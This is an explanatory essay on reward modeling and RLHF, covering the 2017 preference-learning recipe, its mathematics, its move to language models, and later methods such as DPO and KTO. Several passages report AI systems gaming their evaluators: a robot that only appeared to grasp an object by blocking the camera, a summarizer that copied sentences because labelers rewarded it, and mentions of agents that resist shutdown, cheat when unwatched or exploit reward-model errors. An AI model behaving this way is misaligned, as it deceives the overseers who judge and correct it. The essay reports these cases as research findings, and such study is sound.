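# Was the reward-modeling bet about human comparison data or about a separate learned reward model?

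## The 2017 training recipe and its three parts

Reward modeling is a way of training an AI system toward a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare examples of the system's behavior and say which they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those judgments, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score well on that model. Between about 2015 and 2020, a group of AI safety researchers bet that this was a way to align AI systems, or make them pursue what people actually want.

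The method later helped to produce chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Newer methods have dropped one or another of its parts, so people who agree on what happened can still disagree about whether the bet paid off. The parts are easiest to see in the algorithm that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested on video games and simulated robots.

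### Training without a written goal

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. The program chooses actions using a rule called its policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability to each action, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In an Atari game, the reward is easy to supply because the game keeps score.

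Most of what people want done has no built-in score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function will often reward behavior that nobody wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but that is difficult when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. A person could also watch the robot and give rewards directly, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and somebody would have to sit through all of it. The 2017 solution was to ask people for a small number of judgments and use a model to supply the rest.

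### Three processes at once

The algorithm maintains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model takes an observation and an action and outputs a number. Three processes run in parallel and continually update the two networks.

In one process, the policy acts in the game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts. The algorithm does not use the game's real score. Because the reward model keeps changing during training, the researchers chose learning algorithms that work well even when the reward changes.

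Meanwhile, people compare. The software cuts clips of one to two seconds out of the policy's behavior and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the software throws the pair away. The contractors who did most of this work had a description of the task one or two sentences long, and they needed three to five seconds for an average pair. To spend their time well, the researchers trained several reward models on different resamplings of the data and sent out the pairs on which these models disagreed most. (It was a crude trick, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.)

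The remaining process fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. The policy then trains against the updated reward model, its behavior changes, and people receive new clips to compare.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the method beat a standard algorithm at the racing game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

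### From a preference to a number

A person who compares two clips says only which one is better, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Add up the predicted rewards over clip A and call the total R(A), and do the same for clip B. The model then assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

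Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) gives an equivalent form, the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. The gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a single score means nothing in isolation. The formula is an assumption about how people choose. In *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course on these methods, Lambert calls it a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

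To fit the reward model, the algorithm looks for the network settings that make the recorded judgments most probable. It does so by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −[μ(A) × log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) × log P(B preferred to A)]

Here μ records the person's answer. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If they called it a tie, both are one half.

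Suppose the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if they choose B. Training changes the scores to reduce the loss, with a stronger push when the prediction was further off. If the person chose A, the scores are pushed further apart with a strength of 0.27, and if they chose B, the scores are pushed together with a strength of 0.73. Over thousands of comparisons, clips that people tend to prefer end up with higher scores, and so do similar clips that nobody has compared.

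The 2017 version also adjusted for people pressing the wrong button, which they sometimes do even when one clip is obviously better. Under the plain formula, a single slip with a score gap of 10 would produce a loss of about 10 and distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 5%, so the loss from one surprising answer can't go much above 3.

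### The parts, and two choices that people confuse with them

The recipe therefore has three parts:

- **Comparisons:** judgments that one output is better than another.
- **A separate reward model:** a network trained on those judgments, which can score outputs that nobody has judged.
- **Policy optimization:** changing the policy so that its own outputs score higher.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method in nearly the same way, into "feedback collection, reward modeling, and policy optimization". Its first part is a little broader, since feedback need not be a comparison.

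A training recipe can omit any one of the three parts and keep the other two. A reward model can learn from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. A policy can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023. A reward model can also be used without policy optimization, for instance to pick the best of several outputs from a fixed policy.

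Whether the judge is human is a separate choice that often gets mixed up with these parts. In many of the 2017 experiments, a program compared the true rewards of the two clips and reported which was higher, while everything else ran as before. The phrase "human comparison data" therefore combines a form of judgment (comparing) with a source of judgment (people), and a method can keep one without the other. Lambert describes the standard data as the work of "a human (or AI) annotator".

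The other choice is whether to collect the judgments throughout training or only at the start. A reward model trained only on the early policy's behavior has no data on what the policy does once it improves, so its scores there may be badly wrong. In 2017 the researchers collected comparisons throughout training, and the results were worse when they collected them only at the start. That difference reflects when the comparisons were collected, which is a separate choice from whether to use a reward model. A reward model can learn from a fixed dataset, and a policy trained without one can learn from fresh comparisons of its own latest outputs.

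### How the recipe reached language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the recipe from robots and games to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they trained to continue stories in a given style and to summarize texts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts and monitored label quality more closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate such references. To create InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to the varied requests that customers had sent to OpenAI, with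 about 40 contractors as judges. The contractors preferred the outputs of InstructGPT's 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The recipe has since become one stage among several. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

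| Work | What people judged | When they judged | What the policy was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Two short clips | Throughout training | Game players and simulated robots |
| Ziegler and colleagues | The best of four texts | Throughout, or once (they tried both) | GPT-2, 774 million parameters |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries | In large batches, with retraining in between | GPT-3-style models, up to 6.7 billion parameters |
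| Ouyang and colleagues | A ranking of four to nine responses | Mostly on outputs from before reinforcement learning | GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters |

The move to language changed the recipe in two ways that matter later. The reward model now gave one score to a whole response, where the 2017 version had scored every step of a clip. And the policy no longer started from nothing. It started as a language model that could already write, and researchers wanted to keep that ability. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

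R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response, and r is the reward model's score. The policy in training gives the response a probability π(y|x), and the starting model, or reference policy, gives it ρ(y|x). The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to write a response, that response loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the text coherent and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy.

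### Two meanings of "RLHF"

This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the term has never had a single settled meaning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the term came into use in 2021 and 2022, while the 2017 researchers had used the term preference-based reinforcement learning.

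In the narrow sense, RLHF is reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human judgments. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) uses this definition, so it lists DPO among the "RL-free" alternatives. In the broad sense, RLHF covers more or less any training on human ratings. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) divides RLHF into reward-based and reward-free methods and puts DPO in the second group. The subtitle of *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) refers to "RL-Free Methods in RLHF", which is a contradiction under the narrow definition. Kaufmann and colleagues accept that RLHF does not require a learned reward, but they restrict their survey to methods that have one and admit that the definitions are not universally agreed.

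The confusion has led people to misattribute a model's behavior. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its writer's earlier claim that RLHF caused the odd, repetitive behavior of OpenAI's model text-davinci-002. Dozens of people had discussed the claim over several months without anyone objecting. OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained the model by imitation, on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This training used human feedback but no reinforcement learning against a reward model. The highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, however, and a reader pointed out that some of those might have acquired the behavior from RLHF in the narrow sense.

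The argument about the bet has the same ambiguity. Suppose a company successfully trains a chatbot with DPO on human comparisons. This is another success for RLHF in the wide sense, but in the narrow sense it shows that the company could do without RLHF. Suppose another company has an AI system make the comparisons, fits a reward model to them and runs reinforcement learning against that model. It has kept the reward model and reinforcement learning of the narrow definition but dropped the human ratings that the wide one requires. Whether either result shows that "RLHF worked" depends on which parts the term refers to. From here on, "RLHF" means the recipe with all three parts and human judges, except where a source's wider use is noted.

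## What the researchers said they were betting on, and what was new

The researchers behind the 2017 recipe wrote down their aims several times between about 2015 and 2019. They agreed the problem was that an AI system may serve its users very badly by successfully pursuing a badly written goal, but they disagreed somewhat about which part of the recipe mattered most.

### The aims as stated in 2017 and 2019

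*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents in AI systems, some of which come from giving a system the wrong objective. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote that paper, then worked together on the 2017 recipe. In the public announcement, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they and Alex Ray said they aimed to remove the need for people to write goal functions. They had spent two hours writing one for the backflip, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one the robot learned from under an hour of human comparisons.

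Christiano and colleagues set four requirements for a solution: it should work on tasks where people can recognize good behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts do the teaching, scale to large problems, and use little of people's time. They describe the technique separately, in a single sentence that differs between two versions of the paper. In one version, the approach is to learn a reward function from human feedback and then optimize it. In the NeurIPS version, they add that the feedback consists of comparisons.

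Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people compare clips more consistently than they score them. In early experiments with text, Ziegler and colleagues also found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores, and their tests with simulated judges showed that comparisons were "almost as useful" as scores. Even when a program supplied exact scores, Christiano and colleagues got much better results on the simulated robots by training the reward model to predict comparisons rather than scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

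Ziegler and colleagues moved to language because they thought learning rewards for it was key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe in the real world, since people often express what they value in words. Their longer-term reason was that a system that can explain itself could help people judge it more accurately. Several of the more ambitious alignment proposals of the time depended on this kind of help.

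### Reward modeling as the separation of goal and behavior

Leike, Krueger and colleagues stated the program most explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a year after the first experiments. They asked how to create agents that behave as their users intend, and proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback, then training a policy to optimize it with reinforcement learning. They called this reward modeling and described it as separating the "What?" from the "How?". Christiano and colleagues had already written in their 2017 conference abstract that their approach "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it".

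This definition requires a separately learned reward model but allows many kinds of data. Leike and colleagues accept comparisons, numerical scores, demonstrations and examples of the desired end state. They also count inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward that person is pursuing, as a form of reward modeling. A method that trains a policy directly on human comparisons would not qualify, because it doesn't learn a separate reward model. The researchers wanted the reward model to be separate partly so that people could inspect the learned goal on its own, and partly so that nobody would have to judge everything the agent did.

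Their ambition was large. They hoped that a good enough reward model would deal with a whole class of safety problems at once, including agents that resist being switched off, cause needless side effects, or cheat when nobody is watching. They supported this with a short argument:

1. Take the set of all possible histories in which the agent avoids these problems, and suppose that the set isn't empty.
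2. Define a reward function that pays the agent every few steps if its history so far belongs to the set, and pays nothing otherwise.
3. A policy that is optimal for this reward function will behave well.

The argument establishes only that a suitable reward function exists. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it must still be learned from a realistic amount of feedback, that the reward model must generalize correctly to new situations, and that the policy must end up close to optimal. They present the program as a research direction with no guarantee of success. They suggest that its greatest weakness may be that agents find behavior the reward model wrongly scores highly. They also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, and consider only one agent and one user.

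### Two assumptions

One of the program's two assumptions is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning models can already learn concepts nobody can define precisely, such as what makes a picture look like a cat. They argue that, with enough labeled examples, a model could also learn the fuzzy concepts behind a person's intentions.

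The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. If this holds, people can train agents to do things that they can't do themselves. Leike and colleagues compare this to a computer science problem in which you have a map of cities and roads and want a round trip that visits every city exactly once. With known methods, finding such a route can take exponentially long in the worst case, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route by following it. They acknowledge that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as answering it, because the answer gives the judge very little to work with. They think judging is easier again if the agent also has to explain its answer.

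The analogy is weaker than it looks because most human judgments, unlike routes, can't be checked with an exact test. People can find something easy to judge and still judge it wrongly. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

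Ziegler and colleagues ran into a subtler version of this problem with summaries. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The researchers also suspected that some labelers were checking for copied sentences because that is a fast way to confirm accuracy. This put both assumptions under strain. Judging was easy, but the model still learned what the labelers rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted.

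Some tasks are too hard for an unaided person to judge. For these, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents that people have already trained help them judge the next one. Suppose a user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so helper agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each helper's task is easier than writing a novel, and people train the helpers with reward modeling too. Nobody knew whether small errors by the helpers would grow into large ones as the process was repeated.

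As the chain gets longer, the person does less of the judging and machines do more. So under the 2018 plan, AI systems would already take over much of the evaluation, although people would still train the helpers and have the final word. A later method that relies on AI feedback is therefore not a departure from this version of the bet just because people do less of the labeling. It is a bigger departure if no person is left anywhere in the chain.

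### Christiano's version: learning from expensive judgments

Christiano, by contrast, had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences. Developers would then train the system to take highly rated actions. He contrasted this with trying to write down human values as a formula. He expected serious trouble with the simple version because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to step in.

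Before 2017, however, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to had a more mundane objection, which was that human evaluations cost too much to train on. As long as they believed this, they had little interest in the deeper difficulties. Christiano worked on the recipe partly to remove that objection.

He raised the same concern in his early essays. In *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital, he considered a system that answers questions. Answers written by people can be reused to train any number of such systems, but ratings apply only to the answers one system gives, and new ratings are needed as those answers change during training. He proposed to "train an evaluator to predict these ratings" while the question-answering system trained on the evaluator's output. The 2017 recipe has the same basic structure.

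The evaluator was one of several ways to get more use out of human judgments. The essay also suggests asking people only about the most informative cases and combining their ratings with other kinds of data. Christiano hadn't yet decided between scores and comparisons, but he saw one advantage in comparisons. People may want to raise their standards as a system improves, and absolute scores would then need constant adjustment, while a judgment that one answer is better than another would still hold.

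Christiano also raised cost in his other writing from these years. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Kumar (2016) published the summary of a $50,000 grant project, in which Christiano warned that human control becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI grows more capable. In Arbital's *Reward engineering*, he predicted that reinforcement learning would probably need "complex proxies" for expensive human feedback, and a reward model is one such proxy.

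Christiano also cared less than Leike and colleagues about having an explicit goal. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, he defended training agents to take the actions their overseer would most approve of. Other researchers had objected that learning people's goals would be easier and more powerful. Christiano replied that an agent seeking approval could always infer those goals and use them to predict what the overseer would approve of. But it would treat the inferred goals as an approximation and could depart from them when it predicted that people would object to the result.

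Even the use of real people in 2017 was partly about presentation. Christiano considered using only synthetic feedback, with a program answering the comparisons, to show that a practical number of answers was enough. Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that using people straight away would be more compelling. The published experiments used both human and synthetic feedback.

Christiano gave this account of his motives years later, when answering critics who thought the research had done more harm than good, and he may have made it neater in hindsight. But his early essays support its central point, since they treat the cost of human judgment as the obstacle and a learned evaluator as one way around it.

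Neither version of the bet makes human comparisons essential, but the two differ on how to classify some successes. Suppose a developer trains a policy directly on human comparisons, at a reasonable cost, and it does what people want. For Leike and colleagues, this would be an alternative to reward modeling. For Christiano, it would still be training on expensive human evaluations, which was the core of what he wanted to make practical. The reward model still mattered to him, because he thought the 2017 work shared one ingredient with more ambitious proposals, which was learning a reward from an expensive overseer. Those proposals include recursive reward modeling and debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges the argument.

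### Earlier ways to learn from comparisons

Researchers had been training agents on people's preferences for years before 2017. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) sort the methods by whether the algorithm uses the preferences to learn a policy, a model that predicts which of two options is better, or a utility function, which gives each option a number. (They prefer "utility" to "reward" because the estimate can change as the algorithm learns more about the person.) Three methods from 2012 show the difference. In each, the judge compares trajectories, which are records of what the agent saw and did over a stretch of time.

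**Learning a policy.** Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli started with a range of possible policies and a probability for each. Their algorithm repeatedly draws two policies, runs both, and asks the judge which of the resulting trajectories is better. It assumes that the judge has an ideal policy in mind and tends to prefer whichever trajectory is closer to what that policy would do. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, the chance of each answer follows a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model:

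P(A preferred to B, if π is the ideal policy) = Φ([d(B) − d(A)] / (√2 × σ))

Here d(A) is the average distance between trajectory A and the trajectories that policy π produces, and σ allows for mistakes by the judge. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose A is at a distance of 1 from what the policy would do, B is at a distance of 3, and √2 × σ is 2. The formula then gives Φ(1), or about an 84% chance that the judge prefers A. If the judge prefers A, this policy becomes more probable, and policies that made this answer unlikely become less probable. After enough answers, the algorithm returns the most probable policy, without ever running reinforcement learning against a reward.

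The method depends on a sensible measure of the distance between two trajectories, which is hard to find for complicated tasks. Wilson and his co-authors also tested it only with simulated judges.

Christiano and colleagues describe the same method differently, saying that it assumes the reward is the distance to an unknown target policy, with smaller distances being better, and then estimates that reward. Both descriptions are reasonable, because once you know the target policy, you can score any trajectory by how close it comes to that policy, so learning the policy also gives you a reward. Methods with and without a reward function were already hard to separate in 2012, and the same difficulty arose later for language models with DPO.

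**Learning a preference model.** Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two actions is better in a given situation. Their algorithm picks some situations and tries every available action in each one, following the current policy afterward. The judge compares the outcomes. The algorithm then trains a classifier for every pair of actions to predict which of the two is better in a new situation.

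Suppose a car can steer left, steer right or brake. Each of the three pairs of actions has its own classifier, which casts one vote. If steering left beats both steering right and braking, it gets two votes and the car steers left. The algorithm then repeats the process with the improved policy. A separate model of people's preferences therefore need not be a reward model, because this one learns from comparisons but only predicts winners and doesn't score outcomes individually.

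**Learning a utility function.** Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag came closest to the 2017 recipe. Their algorithm groups similar situations together and describes a trajectory by the share of time that it spends in each group. The utility of the trajectory is a weighted sum of these shares, and the algorithm learns the weights from comparisons. When the judge prefers A to B, the loss is

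loss = max(0, 1 − [U(A) − U(B)])

Suppose a robot is either upright or on the floor, and the current weights are 2 for upright and −1 for fallen. A trajectory that is upright 90% of the time has a utility of 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.7. One that is upright 40% of the time gets 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2. The gap is 1.5, so if the judge preferred the first trajectory, the loss is zero and the weights stay as they are. (The loss in the 2017 recipe would be about 0.2 for the same gap, and would go on pushing the scores apart a little.)

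The algorithm then searches for a policy with high utility, while favoring behavior that would reveal more about what the judge wants. It shows the judge a new trajectory next to the best one so far, updates the weights and repeats the process. It has all three parts of the recipe: comparisons, a separate learned score, and a policy trained to do well on that score. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach".

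### Reward models without comparisons, and feedback without a reward model

Other early methods had only some of the parts. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. In TAMER, a person watches the agent act and gives positive or negative feedback. TAMER learns a function that predicts this feedback, and the agent uses the predictions to choose its actions. As Christiano and colleagues point out, this is a reward function learned from ratings, without comparisons. TAMER worked on tasks that an agent could learn orders of magnitude faster than the tasks Christiano and colleagues used.

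COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues presented earlier in 2017, uses a person's feedback to adjust the policy directly, without a reward model. It treats the feedback as a judgment of how much better or worse an action was than what the agent would normally do. This fits the way people teach. A trainer may praise a clumsy jump at first and stop praising it once the robot can do better. Treating the feedback as a fixed reward function would wrongly imply that the trainer had changed their mind about the jump.

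The drawback is that the agent learns only while someone is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues thought this was infeasible for Atari games and would take too much human time even for their simplest tasks. In the backflip task, for example, the simulated robot gathered about 70 hours of experience while the evaluator spent less than an hour on comparisons, according to OpenAI.

Leike and colleagues raise another problem with both methods. They class TAMER's feedback as a judgment of long-run value and COACH's as a judgment of advantage. Giving either kind well requires knowing roughly what the best behavior looks like, which is more than a person needs to know to compare finished outcomes.

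| Method | What the judge provided | Separate reward model? | How the algorithm found a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER (2009) | Positive or negative feedback | Yes | Chose actions using predicted feedback |
| Wilson and co-authors (2012) | Comparisons of trajectories, from simulated judges | No, though the ideal policy implies a score | Picked the most probable policy |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) | Comparisons of what different actions led to | No, the model predicted the better action | Let the predictions vote |
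| Akrour and co-authors (2012) | Comparisons of whole trajectories | Yes, a weighted sum of features | Searched for a policy with high utility |
| COACH (2017) | Feedback on the agent's current behavior | No | Adjusted the policy directly |
| Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons of short clips | Yes, a neural network | Deep reinforcement learning |

### What was new was the scale

Every part of the 2017 method had a precedent, and at least one earlier method had combined them all. Christiano and colleagues didn't claim otherwise, and described their "key contribution" as making human feedback work at the scale of deep reinforcement learning, which let them teach far more complicated behavior than earlier methods had.

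Akrour and his colleagues had worked on continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently). The simulated robots of 2017 had dozens, and the Atari games came without hand-designed features. A weighted sum was no longer enough to represent the reward, so the researchers used neural networks. This required them to average several reward models, run the training processes in parallel and choose different reinforcement learning algorithms.

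In 2017 the researchers also had contractors compare clips of a second or two, whereas judges in earlier work had compared whole trajectories. As a result, the 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work but less than ten times as much human time.

This helps explain why Wirth and colleagues say the 2017 method needs a lot of preferences, while Christiano and colleagues call it economical. The method needs many judgments, but each takes only a few seconds. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues include it as a way of learning a utility function, and credit it with greatly improving scalability and allowing much more expressive utility functions. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labor, assuming 5,000 comparisons by someone on the US minimum wage. With the two costs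 this close, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

The researchers wrote that learning a separate reward model had cut the amount of human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand, compared with having a person supply the reward throughout training. They didn't test whether a policy could learn equally well from the same comparisons without a reward model, so their experiments show that the full method needed a practical amount of human input, but not whether the reward model was necessary.

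## Human comparisons: the form of the judgment and who gives it

If the bet was about human comparison data, it rested on the claims that judges should compare outputs instead of grading them one at a time, and that the judges should be people. Since 2017, researchers have tested each claim by changing that part of the method and keeping most of the rest the same.

### Exact scores against comparisons

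Christiano and colleagues tested the first claim by training the reward model on scores instead of comparisons. A program provided the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it by minimizing the squared error. In principle, scores are more useful than comparisons because two scores show which clip is better and by how much.

Even so, comparisons worked clearly better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. Suppose most clips earn between 0 and 10, while a few earn about 1,000. Missing one of the large rewards by 5% gives a squared error of 2,500, while predicting 0 for a clip that earned 10 gives only 100. Training therefore mostly reduces errors on the large rewards and does little to capture the differences between ordinary clips. A reward model that learns from comparisons only has to predict which clip is preferred,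 so it avoids most of this problem.

Neither form of judgment consistently did better on the Atari games. The researchers had clipped the rewards in those games, so the reward model was in effect predicting only their sign, which avoided the problem of scale. They couldn't do this for the robots, because the relative sizes of the robots' rewards matter for learning.

A program generated every label in this test, so the result is about how easily a network learns from each kind of label, not how consistently people label.

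### Learning from single good-or-bad labels

An even simpler judgment is to call one output good or bad, as users do when they click a thumbs-up button. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only this kind of judgment. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Like DPO, KTO trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Comparing the two is therefore a fairly direct test of whether the labels need to be comparisons, although the methods also use different loss functions.

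KTO first measures how far the policy has moved toward a response y to a prompt x:

r = log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

As before, π is the policy in training and ρ is the reference policy. KTO then compares r with a reference point z, which is the average of r over the policy's own responses. In the simplest version, the loss is

loss = 1 − σ(β × (r − z)) if the label is "good"

loss = 1 − σ(β × (z − r)) if the label is "bad"

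Here σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.5, z is 0, and the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to write the response, so r is 2. The loss is about 0.27 if the label is "good" and 0.73 if it is "bad". Training makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. If the policy raises the probability of good responses in a crude way, z rises too and the policy makes no progress. KTO therefore still makes a comparison of sorts, but it compares each response with the policy's average response rather than with a particular rival that a judge saw.

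With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In most of these experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues made the labels by splitting comparisons, calling the preferred response good and the other bad, so KTO might have benefited from the pairs. To check, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO on only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. It beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO with all the pairs. The margins of error were nearly 4 points each way, so this shows that KTO kept up with DPO without pairs, but not that it was better.

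The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of math problems, where replacing DPO with KTO raised the score from 40.0% to 53.5%. With one response per prompt, KTO still reached 50.0%. On tests of general knowledge and coding, the two methods scored less than a point apart. The models were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, so the comparisons that KTO did not use weren't made by humans.

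One reason a weaker label can work so well is that surprising examples have little effect on training with KTO. In the 2017 recipe, the reward model changes most when a judgment contradicts a confident prediction. With KTO, the update shrinks to almost zero when r is very far above or below z. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it may also prevent the model from learning from correct examples that are hard to learn.

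Ethayarajh and colleagues got a similar result with an even cruder method. They gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then trained on this fixed data with a version of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The method matched DPO on every model except the largest, though it was unstable and hard to tune. Some of the success of comparison-based training may therefore come from the loss function rather than the comparisons. Researchers have continued to use KTO. *MR-Align* (2025), for instance, applies it to make reasoning models more factual.

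### Ratings, rankings and strength of preference

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues ran the closest modern counterpart to the 2017 test. They simulated six kinds of feedback, including comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations and corrections, and trained a separate reward model on each. They used ten environments, most of them robot simulations. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions, which give a value to a whole group of similar situations, usually performed best overall but would be hard to collect from people.

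The ratings in this experiment didn't have the scale problem of 2017, because the researchers sorted the true rewards into ten equal bands and used the band number as the rating. That may be why ratings were competitive this time. But the judges were again programs. When the researchers added errors to the labels, reward models trained on ratings and those trained on comparisons both became noticeably less accurate.

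Results with language models are similar. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons using RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The best model trained on ratings got 93.0%. The best one trained only on comparisons got 92.7% when the data included how strongly the judges preferred one response, and 91.5% when it didn't. Training first on ratings and then on comparisons gave 93.7%, probably because the two kinds of data contain different information.

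The strength of a preference is the subject of a more basic objection to comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no algorithm can always find the best model from plain comparisons of responses. The argument is short:

1. Take two models that give different responses to only two prompts. Model A is better on the first prompt and model B on the second.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response is better on each prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model A, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model B.
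3. Both developers would give exactly the same comparisons, so any algorithm that sees only comparisons must choose the same model for both. It is wrong for one of them.

One prompt might be a medical question that only model A answers safely, and another a question where model B's response is better only in its spelling. The Bradley-Terry model is meant to estimate the strength of a preference from how often people choose one response over the other, but nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the two estimates would be similar. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, which can't show how often people prefer one response to the other.

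Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Labelers reported that this took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred as a whole. A version of DPO that used the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In full training, the two versions chose the preferred response about equally often, but the version with amounts did about 4 points better when cases were weighted by amount. It did worse on differences of style.

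The size of the rewards was a problem in 2017, but Whitfill and Slocum treat it as the missing information. The two findings are compatible because Whitfill and Slocum adjusted for each labeler's scale before training. Their labelers still looked at two responses side by side but gave more information in their answers.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a complete set of comparisons leaves fewer possible reward functions than demonstrations do. This is because a judge can compare any two courses of action, while a demonstration shows only that one course of action is at least as good as the others from the same starting point. When feedback is limited, it is often best to use both. In the simple grid worlds of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons were better later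 for refining the reward.

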